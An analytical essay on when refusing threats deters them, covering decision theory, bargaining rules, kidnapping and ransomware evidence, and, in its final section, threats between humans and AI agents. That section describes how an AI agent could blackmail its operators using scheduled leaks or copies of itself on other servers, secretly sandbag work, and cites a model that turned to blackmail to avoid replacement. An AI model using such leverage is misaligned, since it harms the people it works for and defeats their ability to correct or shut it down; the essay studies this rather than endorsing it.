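Even under functional decision theory, whether to refuse blackmail depends on how well the blackmailer predicts the target's response. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the theory recommends refusing. If she makes that mistake more than 0.1% of the time, it recommends paying.

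A second case is a problem for evidential decision theory, which says that an agent should choose the act that it would be best news to learn it had chosen. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. A homeowner who gets the letter and pays can be sure that she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, someone who would pay loses $100,900 on average and someone who would refuse loses $100,000. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse. The predictor threatens no harm, so a rule against giving in to threats would protect the homeowner only if it also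 covered demands like this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it seems odd to refuse a blackmailer who has already started the program. But a target can adopt a refusal policy without accepting their theory. They note that followers of the other two theories would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that an agent benefits from others observing its policy and treating it better as a result, which a causal decision theorist can also value. The theories lead to different choices when the agent never had a chance to commit where the threatener could see it. The developer of an AI agent usually has that chance, since it can choose the agent's policy before anyone threatens the agent.

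### When threats come anyway

Suppose that a target loses 30 by conceding to a threat and 50 by refusing. If known conceders receive a threat in every encounter, known refusers do better only if they receive threats in fewer than 60% of theirs. If conceders receive threats in only half of their encounters, the threshold for refusers falls to 30%. In both cases, refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 40% of the threats that a conceder would receive.

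The break-even rate is the size of the demand divided by that of the harm, so it is 60% here and 0.1% in the blackmail case. When the harm is larger relative to the demand, a refuser can make fewer mistakes before refusing becomes worse than giving in.

A threatener has to guess which targets would refuse, so it will probably make some mistakes. Suppose that half of all targets are refusers, and that a committed threatener can tell them from conceders with 90% accuracy. A target that looks like a refuser then has a 10% chance of conceding. A threat is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 25%, so the threatener doesn't threaten it. Refusers lose 5 on average, compared with 27 for conceders, because the threatener mistakes only one in ten refusers for conceders.

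If the threatener can tell refusers from conceders with 70% accuracy, a target that looks like a refuser still has a 30% chance of conceding. The threatener therefore threatens everyone, and refusers lose 50 each time while conceders lose 30. If only one target in ten is a refuser, the threatener needs an accuracy above 96% before it will leave any target alone. So a refusal policy works poorly for the first few targets that adopt it, and better as it becomes common.

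Other threateners will not be deterred even if they read the target correctly, because they committed themselves earlier or would enjoy the harm. Suppose ten parties would threaten a target that concedes. If two of them misread a target that refuses, two have already committed and one enjoys the harm, then *s* is 0.5 and the average loss from refusing is 25, slightly less than the loss from conceding. If seven of the ten were undeterred, the average loss from refusing would be 35, which is more than the loss from conceding.

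### Threateners who commit before looking

DiGiovanni's main objection is that some threateners may already have committed to their threats. The argument for refusing assumes that the other side will choose its policy as the best response to yours. But you didn't choose your policy as a response to theirs, because that would have left you open to exploitation, and they may have reasoned the same way. A threatener that expects many targets to give in to an unchangeable demand may commit to one before finding out what any particular target would do. If it then meets a refuser, it will regret committing, but both sides will still suffer.

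Updatelessness does not solve this problem, because a threatener can be updateless too. If each side ignores the other's commitment to avoid weakening its own position, they are back in a commitment race.

A threatener may gain more by checking which targets will give in before it commits to a threat. Suppose that half of all targets give in to any threatener. A threatener that checks first threatens only those targets and gains an average of 15 across all targets. If it commits without checking and the same half give in, it averages only 10, because it has to punish the rest.

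However, some targets may refuse a threatener that looks first but give in to one that has already committed. This could be sensible, because refusing the first makes it go away, while refusing the second means losing 50 instead of 30 and changes nothing. If more than an eighth of all targets do this, in addition to the half who always give in, a threatener does better by committing blindly than by looking. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* describes the same incentive in bargaining between programs. If Alice's program demands more from anyone who looked at it before committing, Bob may prefer not to look, even though this risks a conflict.

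Mikhail Samin replies, in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, that a target need not care when the other side committed. If the target responds to an early commitment as it would to a late one, the threatener gains nothing by committing early. He is right about the incentives, and if every target did this, the eighth would shrink to zero. But a threatener has to expect this response before it looks, and each target that refuses a blind threatener loses an extra 20 for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

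Another reply is that advanced agents will reason alike, so each can expect the other to settle on the same fair policy. DiGiovanni doubts that they would be similar enough, since two agents may accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts in their calculations. A commenter called interstice suggested that agents could learn, from experience or reasoning, that most others won't accept an unfair deal, and moderate their demands accordingly. DiGiovanni answered that the same reasoning would also support giving in to unfair demands when others are committed to making them.

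Targets may still have some advantage. A comment on Samin's post mentions that they could cooperate with each other, but adds that other factors might favour threateners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might reason that it could as easily have been the target as the threatener. In the worked example, a successful threat only moves 30 from one side to the other, while a failed one loses the two sides 60 in total, so an agent that gave equal weight to both positions would want nobody to make threats. That gives it a reason not to make them itself only if it thinks that others' decisions follow its own closely enough.

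The essay also considers a case where an advanced AI can predict a human almost perfectly but the human can't predict the AI at all. This could help the human, because the AI can see the human's commitments and has to take them into account. A human who has firmly decided to refuse threats would then deter the AI from making them, but a human who has firmly decided to threaten the AI might also extract a concession from it.

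DiGiovanni expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but objects to the claim that a refusal policy guarantees it. That seems right. A credible refusal policy removes the reason to threaten for anyone who checks a target's policy before committing to a threat, but whether they check depends on what they already expected of targets in general.

### Deciding what to refuse

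An agent that refuses all threats must first decide which proposals are threats, which depends on its baseline. Commenters on Samin's post raised the case of a bank that says "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". A borrower who refused to give in would soon be homeless. The bank would repossess the house to recover its money, so this is a warning rather than a threat in Schelling's sense. Samin agrees that an agent should pay its rent for the same reason, because a landlord evicts a non-paying tenant to let the flat to someone who will pay.

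A boulder rolling towards your car raises a different difficulty. You should swerve, but that gives an extortionist a reason to imitate a boulder, for instance by making itself unable to respond to your policy or by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate. Samin's answer depends on where the boulder came from. You should swerve if nobody rolled it to influence you, but treat it as a threat if somebody did, or if somebody made themselves into a boulder because they expected you to swerve. You can apply the same test to a threatener who enjoys the harm. If it would have harmed you anyway, paying it to stop is a trade, but if it acquired the taste in order to extort people, paying rewards that choice. The distinction is sensible, but it requires the target to know the threatener's history, which a threatener has good reason to hide.

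Punishment by the state is harder to classify. Samin thinks that threatening punishment only to deter people would not work on smarter agents. A commenter replied that the state would gain from punishing them anyway, as an example to others. But an extortionist with a reputation to protect also gains by making an example of a refuser. If that gain turned its threat into a warning, a refusal policy would fail against the most practised extortionists. To avoid this, the baseline has to exclude any benefit from making later threats more believable. Much criminal punishment would then count as a threat too, unless the baseline also accounts for what the state is entitled to do.

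Two parties with different baselines can each believe they are refusing extortion. Suppose a supply contract has expired, and the supplier's AI agent says deliveries will stop on Friday unless the price goes up. The buyer's agent treats continued deliveries at the old price as the baseline, so it sees a threat. It refuses and says it will move the company's other orders elsewhere if deliveries stop. The supplier's agent treats having no contract as the baseline, so it sees its own demand as an offer and the buyer's reply as a threat. It refuses too. Each agent has followed its policy correctly, but both companies lose a deal they wanted. Both would have done better with less rigid policies.

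### Refusing some of the time

A target can discourage unfair demands without always refusing them. Samin explains a method that Yudkowsky described in the online novel *planecrash*. Suppose the first player in an ultimatum game proposes how to split 10 units, and both players get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. The second player thinks 5 each is fair. If the first player offers her 4 and keeps 6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then gets slightly less than 5 on average, and would have done better to offer 5.

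| Offer | Other player keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder's average, just under |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.6 |

A player who rejected everything below 5 would get nothing from any of these offers. Yudkowsky's version also lowers the probability of accepting slightly further for worse offers, so that the other player loses more by being greedier. The main advantage is that players who honestly disagree about what is fair can still usually make a deal. If one thinks a 6–4 split is fair and the other insists on 5–5, they agree about five times in six.

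The same method works for threats. In the worked example, a committed threatener needs more than a 25% chance of compliance, so the target can concede up to a quarter of the time without making the threat profitable. If the target concedes 24% of the time, it loses an average of 45.2 per threat, instead of the 50 it would lose by never conceding. The improvement is small because the threatener loses so little by carrying out the threat. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so blackmail is slightly unprofitable even if the victim pays 999 times out of 1,000. If the blackmailer threatens him by mistake, the victim loses about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 he would lose by always refusing.

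These calculations hold only if the threatener loses something whenever the target refuses. A bluffer that backs down loses nothing, so it gains from a target that concedes 24% of the time, and it can keep trying until it succeeds. The target must therefore tell bluffs from real commitments or refuse both. It must also know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin recommends that a target that knows nothing about these gains and losses refuse.

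Repeated offers cause similar trouble. If the second player judges each offer separately, the first can start by offering 1 and raise the offer slightly after each rejection. If she instead announces that she will consider only fair offers after one rejection, the first player can ask for 9. He gets it about half the time and otherwise settles for 5, for an average of about 7. Samin suggests rejecting every opening offer, haggling until the other side reaches its final offer, and only then accepting or rejecting at random. As a commenter objected, it may be hard to tell whether an offer is final, and the other side sometimes has a good reason to improve it, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

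### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Graded refusal needs a standard of fairness, and some standards reward threats. In Nash's theory of bargaining with threats, a threatener that can do more harm gets a larger share. Appel, who writes as Diffractor, looked for a rule without this defect. Appel imagines giving every party buttons that destroy other parties' payoffs. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the presser's own payoff, and each party can press its buttons whatever else it does. Appel calls a rule threat-resistant if adding these buttons doesn't change what anyone gets.

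Appel's proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. Imagine that the threatener acts first, and that the target would then do whatever is best for itself. The threatener pays the target just enough to choose the response with the largest joint total instead, and keeps the rest. Let *a* be the most that the threatener can keep in this way.
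2. Let *b* be the most that the target can keep when the roles are reversed.
3. Let *V* be the largest joint total available. Averaging over the two orders, the threatener gets (*V* + *a* − *b*)/2 and the target gets the remainder.

In the worked example, the target has 30 and can keep it or hand it over, so *V* is 30. If the threatener can't punish, *a* is 0 and *b* is 30, so the threatener gets nothing. Now suppose the threatener has a button that reduces its own payoff by 10 and the target's by 50. Pressing it would lower the joint total by 60 but lower what the target could get for itself by only 50, leaving the threatener 10 worse off. The threatener does better not to press it, so *a* stays at 0 and the threatener still gets nothing.

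| What the threatener can do | Its payoff in Nash's theory | Its ROSE value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Punish, at a cost of 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Punish, and enjoy it by 5 | 27.5 | 5 |
| Bind itself to punish only if the target keeps the money | 20 | 15 |

If the punishment cost the target 500 instead of 50, the threatener's payoff in the second row would rise from 20 to 245 in Nash's theory, provided the target could pay that much. The ROSE value would stay at 0. In the third row, where the threatener enjoys the harm, the target pays the threatener the 5 it would get from punishing.

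The last row shows the rule's main limit, which Appel acknowledges. The rule resists harm that falls on the target whatever it does, but not harm that depends on its response, and a compellent threat is harm of the second kind. If the threatener binds itself to punish only a refusal, the target does best for itself by handing over the money, so *a* rises to 30 and the threatener gets 15, half of what it demanded. A harsher punishment would not increase this amount, so the threatener has no reason to build more destructive weapons.

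Appel proved that when one party can do nothing except pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, including threat resistance. Appel was unsure whether it was the right solution in the general case. When the parties can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and the parties then have to bargain over which to choose.

The parties must also agree to use the rule. DiGiovanni is therefore less interested in finding better symmetric rules than in bargainers' incentives to reject all of them. A threatener that expects to win 30 by committing first has little reason to accept a rule that gives it 15, or nothing.

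## Have refusal policies deterred kidnappers and ransomware gangs?

The American and British governments have long said that they will not pay terrorists for hostages, while several other European governments have paid. Ransomware gangs have forced a similar choice on thousands of organisations by locking or copying their files and demanding money. These cases are probably the best available evidence on whether refusing extortion makes it less common, although nobody designed them as experiments.

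### What a pledge needs to work

In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988), the economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating with hostage-takers. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that a kidnapping attempt fails. The terrorists then decide whether to attempt one. If they take a hostage, the government gives in or refuses.

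As Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain, a pledge never to negotiate works in this model under four conditions:

1. The terrorists believe the pledge.
2. The government knows in advance what refusing will cost it.
3. The terrorists gain only if the government gives in.
4. The government spends enough on protection to make kidnapping attempts fail.

All four conditions are doubtful in practice. A government that means to refuse may change its mind when it learns who the hostages are, so the first condition tends to fail when the second does. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. The third condition fails if a group wants publicity or martyrdom, and no government can make every attempt fail.

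The last two conditions depend on each other. Suppose the group loses 10 if a kidnapping attempt fails, and gains publicity worth *n* if it takes a hostage but gets no ransom. Let *f* be the chance that the attempt fails. If the government always refuses to pay, a kidnapping is worthwhile for the group when *n*(1 − *f*) is greater than 10*f*. The publicity therefore has to be worth more than 2.5 if *f* is 20%, and more than 10 if *f* is 50%.

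If the government always pays, kidnapping is worthwhile until *f*, the chance that it fails, reaches 75%. If long prison sentences raise the loss from a failed kidnapping from 10 to 120, that threshold falls to 20%. Catching and imprisoning kidnappers can therefore deter them even where everybody pays. Refusing to pay may not deter a group that is rarely caught and enjoys the attention.

### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

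Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Canada. The last two groups overlap. Their model treats each month's kidnappings as a random count around an average rate, which can jump at dates estimated from the data. They then examined how the rate responded when kidnappers won concessions.

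Kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period studied. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler describes this as "essentially trading one for one", meaning that each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more kidnapping. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) had also found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

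New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. The think tank compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. Refusing to pay did not seem to spare Americans from capture. Kidnappers took 225 of them, more than any other nationality, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. Of the hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria and none of the four Americans.

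Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviews both studies along with research that Jenkins and others began at the RAND Corporation in the 1970s. The early cases came from South America:

- Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969. Kidnappers then got 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one.
- Uruguay refused, and the kidnappings continued, partly because the guerrillas there wanted publicity.
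- Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to companies. Their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, despite their different policies. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because governments had suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but the police catch so many kidnappers that the crime has not spread. Jenkins finds better evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground".

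### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that there may be more Americans than French people in dangerous places. If there were more than about 1.6 times as many, Americans would have faced a lower risk per person, despite the higher total. Brandt and colleagues reduce this problem by following each group of countries over time. But a kidnapping group that is growing stronger may take more hostages and win more concessions without one causing the other.

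Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether refusal policies deter kidnappers, because researchers who rely on public reports will miss some payments. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a New York Times investigation found that European governments that denied paying ransoms had helped al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates earn at least $125 million. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024) note in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon after promising at the 2013 G8 summit not to pay ransoms.

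It is also unclear who counts as a payer. Jenkins gives the share of kidnappings that ended in concessions in the data that Brandt and colleagues used:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---:|---:|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers got concessions for Americans slightly more often than for citizens of countries thought to pay, and some of those concessions came from other governments. *'No Concessions'?* (Gilbert 2019) observes that American policy only rules out giving the government's own money to a designated terrorist organisation for a civilian. Families, employers and friendly states may still pay, and the US government exchanges prisoners for captured soldiers, so a kidnapper who seizes an American can reasonably hope for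 a concession.

The studies also differ in the questions they address. Brandt and colleagues mainly ask whether winning concessions leads to more kidnappings. New America asks whether citizens of countries that refuse are less likely to become hostages, and what happens to those who are taken. Paying could encourage kidnapping without making the payer's own citizens the main targets. Suppose a French ransom lets a group expand and seize any foreigner it can reach. France gets its hostage back, but Americans and Italians share the extra risk. Likewise, a country that refuses suffers all the harm of refusing but shares the benefit with other countries.

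Part of the disagreement remains. Brandt and colleagues also estimate that by sticking to their policies, the United States and Britain avoided an 87% increase in the rate at which kidnappers took their citizens. New America sees no evidence of such protection, and Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found none in a 2015 West Point study, which Jenkins also reviews. Jenkins suspects that kidnappers often don't know a victim's nationality until afterwards. If so, it is hard to see how a country's policy could protect its own citizens in particular.

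The evidence that refusing endangers people already in captivity is stronger, but the gap between 81% and 25% probably overstates the effect. Jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans. Dozens of former members of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, told Gilbert in interviews that they had taken some captives for ransom and others for political purposes. Islamic State asked several million euros for each European but more than $100 million for two of the Americans, which suggests that it may never have wanted to exchange those two for money. But jihadists also regarded France as an enemy, and French hostages still went free much more often than American ones.

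### Ransomware: fewer payments and more attacks

Ransomware provides many more cases, and the share of victims who pay has fallen a long way. Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* gives figures from the company's own cases helping victims respond to attacks. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a broader estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

| Year | Share paying, Coveware's cases | Share paying, Chainalysis's estimate |
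|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 40.5% | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 37.3% | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 30.3% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | 24.0% | 28.8% |

In 2019, about 77% of Coveware's clients paid a ransom. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to 19%, the lowest on record, according to Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026).

Total payments have fallen much less. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reports that Chainalysis traced roughly $820 million in payments for 2025, 8% less than the year before, although gangs claimed about 50% more attacks. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the number of payments fell by about a third while the average payment rose by about as much. Chainalysis expects to trace more payments for 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* says the total may reach or exceed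 $900 million, which would erase the 8% fall.

The security company GuidePoint saw much the same in its own cases. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that half of its 18 clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, at an average of $240,000. A year later, about six of 29 paid, at an average of $321,000. The gangs' income per victim fell from $120,000 to about $66,000, but their total income from these cases fell by only about 11% because there were more victims. The sample is tiny, and GuidePoint warns that it handles unusually severe cases.

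Attacks have kept rising. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who have not paid, so more refusals mean more published names even if the number of attacks stays the same. There might also have been more attacks if victims had kept paying as they did in 2019. Even so, these figures don't suggest that refusing has made ransomware rarer.

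Survey data cast some doubt on whether payments have fallen. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) draws on 2,158 organisations that had suffered attacks. Among those whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% paid, about the same as the average over the past four years. Coveware's clients have professional advice, and many face only a threat to publish stolen data, so organisations that cannot open their own files may be nearly as willing to pay as before.

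### Bans on paying

Some governments have tried to make refusal compulsory. North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying ransoms in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. There is little evidence so far on whether such bans prevent attacks.

Payment bans could change behaviour a good deal if public bodies obeyed them. In the survey by Sophos (2026), 72% of state and local government victims paid, the highest share of any sector. Under a ban, gangs would also know in advance who will refuse, whereas they can't know that a company has quietly decided not to pay. But a gang that scans the internet for vulnerable computers may not find out whose they are until it has broken in, when it has little to lose by demanding money anyway. An exemption for emergencies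 would give gangs a reason to cause one, for example by shutting down a hospital.

Italy and Colombia both banned ransoms for kidnappings, with little apparent effect. Jenkins warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and turn victims' families into criminals. Argentina's experience suggests that gangs may also move on to private companies, in which case the policy would succeed only for public bodies.

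### Paying for a promise

Victims who pay for a decryption key can test it at once, but those who pay a gang to delete stolen data have only its promise. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that Klue reportedly paid, but that a second group turned out to have samples of the data and could go on extorting Klue's customers.

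Coveware believes that such cases have made victims less willing to pay. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of its clients who faced data theft without encryption paid. This fits the earlier point that doubt about an assurance weakens a threat, but SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports that Coveware also credits better responses by law enforcement, lawyers and security professionals.

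A gang's doubtful promise not to leak stolen data can still be worth paying for if a leak would be disastrous. Suppose the data has a 90% chance of leaking if the victim refuses and a 65% chance if it pays. Paying is then worth up to a quarter of what a leak would cost. A manufacturer that would lose $500,000 from a leak should pay no more than $125,000, but a law firm that would lose $20 million should pay up to $5 million. In 2026 a gang called Silent Ransom concentrated on law firms. The large payments it received helped push Coveware's average ransom payment to $1.88 million in the second quarter, even as the median halved to $150,000. In October, Coveware predicted in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that the campaign would eventually affect most of America's hundred largest law firms.

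### When refusing deters

A refusal policy can deter only attackers who consider it before they attack. Kidnappers who seize whoever is nearby don't do this, and neither do hackers who break into every computer with a certain flaw. These attackers respond to how often victims in general pay, so one victim's refusal does little to protect that victim, and it may cost a great deal. When two large casino companies suffered ransomware attacks within days of each other in 2023, one reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million.

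If enough victims refuse to pay, attacks should eventually become unprofitable, but how many must refuse depends on what an attack costs. In early 2021 the CL0P gang used a single software flaw to steal data from more than a hundred organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% paid, probably bringing in tens of millions of dollars, while the exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand. At $500,000 per payment, the gang would have covered that price even if only one victim in a hundred had paid. Coveware argues that such campaigns have since become much less effective, but CL0P ran a fifth one in late 2025.

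This is why arrests matter so much in the kidnapping cases. They make every attempt riskier, including attempts against people who would pay, and they work on kidnappers who have never heard of the victim's policy. Refusal is a stronger deterrent where attackers already face a serious risk, want only the money, and have no one else nearby to extort. Where attackers risk little, refusing still keeps money from them, which may be reason enough for a government to refuse, but the hostages or the company's customers suffer the consequences.

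According to *The Price of a Life*, kidnap insurers' negotiators do pay, but only after bargaining long enough to convince the kidnappers that they can't get any more money. The bargaining is meant to keep ransoms stable, since one very large payment can lead to more kidnappings and higher demands.

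## What can humans and AI agents threaten each other with?

A ransomware gang has to break into a company before it can threaten to publish the company's files, but an AI agent that manages the company's email can already read them because the company gave it access. The company can restrict, retrain, replace or shut down the agent. Each side could hurt the other, but a threat is effective only if the target believes it, the threatener can bear the consequences of carrying it out, and complying makes the harm less likely.

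### What humans can do to an AI agent

Humans can credibly threaten to shut down an AI agent, and doing so takes little effort. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may modify, restrict or delete it at will. The authorities would probably step in if the system resisted.

Companies retire their models anyway, which weakens the threat of replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company may retire each of its public models, such as February 5, 2027 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that expects retirement whatever it does has little to gain by complying. In the worked example, the probability of harm has to be more than 60 percentage points higher after a refusal than after compliance. If a model puts the chance of replacement at 95% if it refuses and 90% if it complies,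 the difference is only five points. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that legal penalties would add nothing to the deletion that an AI with unwanted goals already expects. A threat to shut a model down today instead of next year would have more force, provided the prospect of shutdown affects the model's behaviour at all.

Developers rarely need to threaten a model with retraining, because retraining it can directly produce the behaviour they want. Retraining works badly when developers can't tell good behaviour from bad, for instance when a model quietly does poor work on a hard research problem. Threats also work badly in those cases, because developers can't punish a refusal they don't notice.

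Restrictions suit a compellent threat better. An operator can take away an agent's internet access, give it back as soon as the agent complies, and punish a small refusal lightly. While the access is cut off, the operator loses whatever the agent would have done online.

### What an AI agent can do to humans

An AI agent's main difficulty is that humans who hear its threat may shut it down before it can act, so it needs something that would outlast it, such as a scheduled email or a copy of itself on another server. With that in place, the agent loses almost nothing by disclosing secrets or ruining someone's reputation, although publishing the material uses up its leverage. An agent already facing deletion has little left to lose. The victim also worries, like a ransomware victim, that the agent will keep the files and make another demand.

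Withholding work is harder to turn into a threat. Human strikers want their employer to notice, but an AI agent that openly refuses to work gives its operator a reason to switch to another model. Doing bad work in secret is safer for the agent but can't win it a concession, because nobody knows what it is demanding. An open strike would be most effective if the operator had no good substitute.

Damage to a database or a power plant could harm humans far more. But an agent can only damage systems it can reach, and it may depend on those systems too. Backups reduce the harm, so the agent can demand less.

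### Promises in both directions

If a human promises to leave an AI alone in return for compliance, the promise is hard to enforce because an AI cannot sue. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that even if money reached an account set up for an AI, humans could take it back later. The AI may also doubt that the promise is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* stresses how much control humans have over what an AI sees and remembers. Developers can train a model on fabricated documents to give it false beliefs, and safety tests often present fictional situations as real, so a generous offer may be another test. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, quotes a model that, in a simulation, dismissed an assurance about its replacement because it "cannot be verified" and then turned to blackmail.

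Humans have a similar problem with an AI's promises. Engineers can check a security flaw as soon as a model keeps its promise to point it out, but if the model agrees not to leak files or sabotage research, they can only keep watching. The promise may not even bind the model in its next conversation, where it may not know about the agreement.

AI agents could give some assurances more convincingly than people can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system might credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas a person can't forget at will. A blackmail victim would still need proof that the system had kept no copy elsewhere.

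### Salib and Goldstein's model

Salib and Goldstein ask what happens when neither side can rely on the other's promises. Their model concerns a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, that could do humanity great harm but might lose a fight. Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack aims to disable the other side for good, and on the human side it includes shutdown and retraining. The AI's payoff comes first:

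| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---:|---:|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein assume that fighting destroys resources, that the winner takes what is left, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Under these assumptions, humans and AI agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack even though both would do better in peace. Threats would not work in this game, because neither side would believe that the other would hold back after getting what it demanded.

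A legal right not to be deleted could keep the peace under some payoffs but not others. Suppose humans may still make the AI work for them but must treat it better, which moves an amount *T* from them to the AI when it obeys. The AI gets *T* and humans get 5,000 − *T*. The AI prefers obeying to fighting if *T* is above 1,000, and humans prefer using the AI to ignoring it if *T* is below 2,000. Salib and Goldstein choose 1,500, which works. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, *T* would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, so no such right could keep the peace. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that costs them money, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

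Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to fight would be useless, since the winner of a fight would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a new vaccine. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack.

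That total assumes the last exchange is worth as much today as the first. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but it can also cap their total value. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so both sides should attack. The decline has to be less than 0.06% per exchange for trading to be worth more than attacking. That condition is easy to meet if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, but hard if they trade once a month.

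The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, regardless of how many exchanges came before the attack. If an attacker could keep its earlier gains, it would lose only the gains from future exchanges by attacking. In that case, if both sides knew when trade would end, Selten's chain-store problem would return, because each side would want to attack before the other did.

Even when lasting trade is worth more than attacking, trading makes sense for each side only if the other is likely enough to trade too. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade and *p* the chance that the other side trades. Trading brings *pV* on average and attacking brings 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better when *p* is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). A side would need to be about 99.9% sure that the other will trade if *V* is 5,001, 50% sure if it is 6,000, and 10% sure if it is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein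 acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, and argue that granting the AI rights would help by showing it that humans intend to trade.

A more basic objection is that property could make a dangerous AI stronger. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and had no use for human work, would have no reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement, and would attach duties to the rights they do grant. Rights would also give humans better threats because, Salib and Goldstein argue, an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could punish small offences with small fines.

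They also argue that rights can't make a fight more likely, because without rights a fight is practically certain. This conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose. They mention that the original situation might instead resemble chicken, or a game in which peace is already stable if both sides expect it. If so, or if humans could keep the AI under control, giving it property might create a new danger.

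### Paying a misaligned AI

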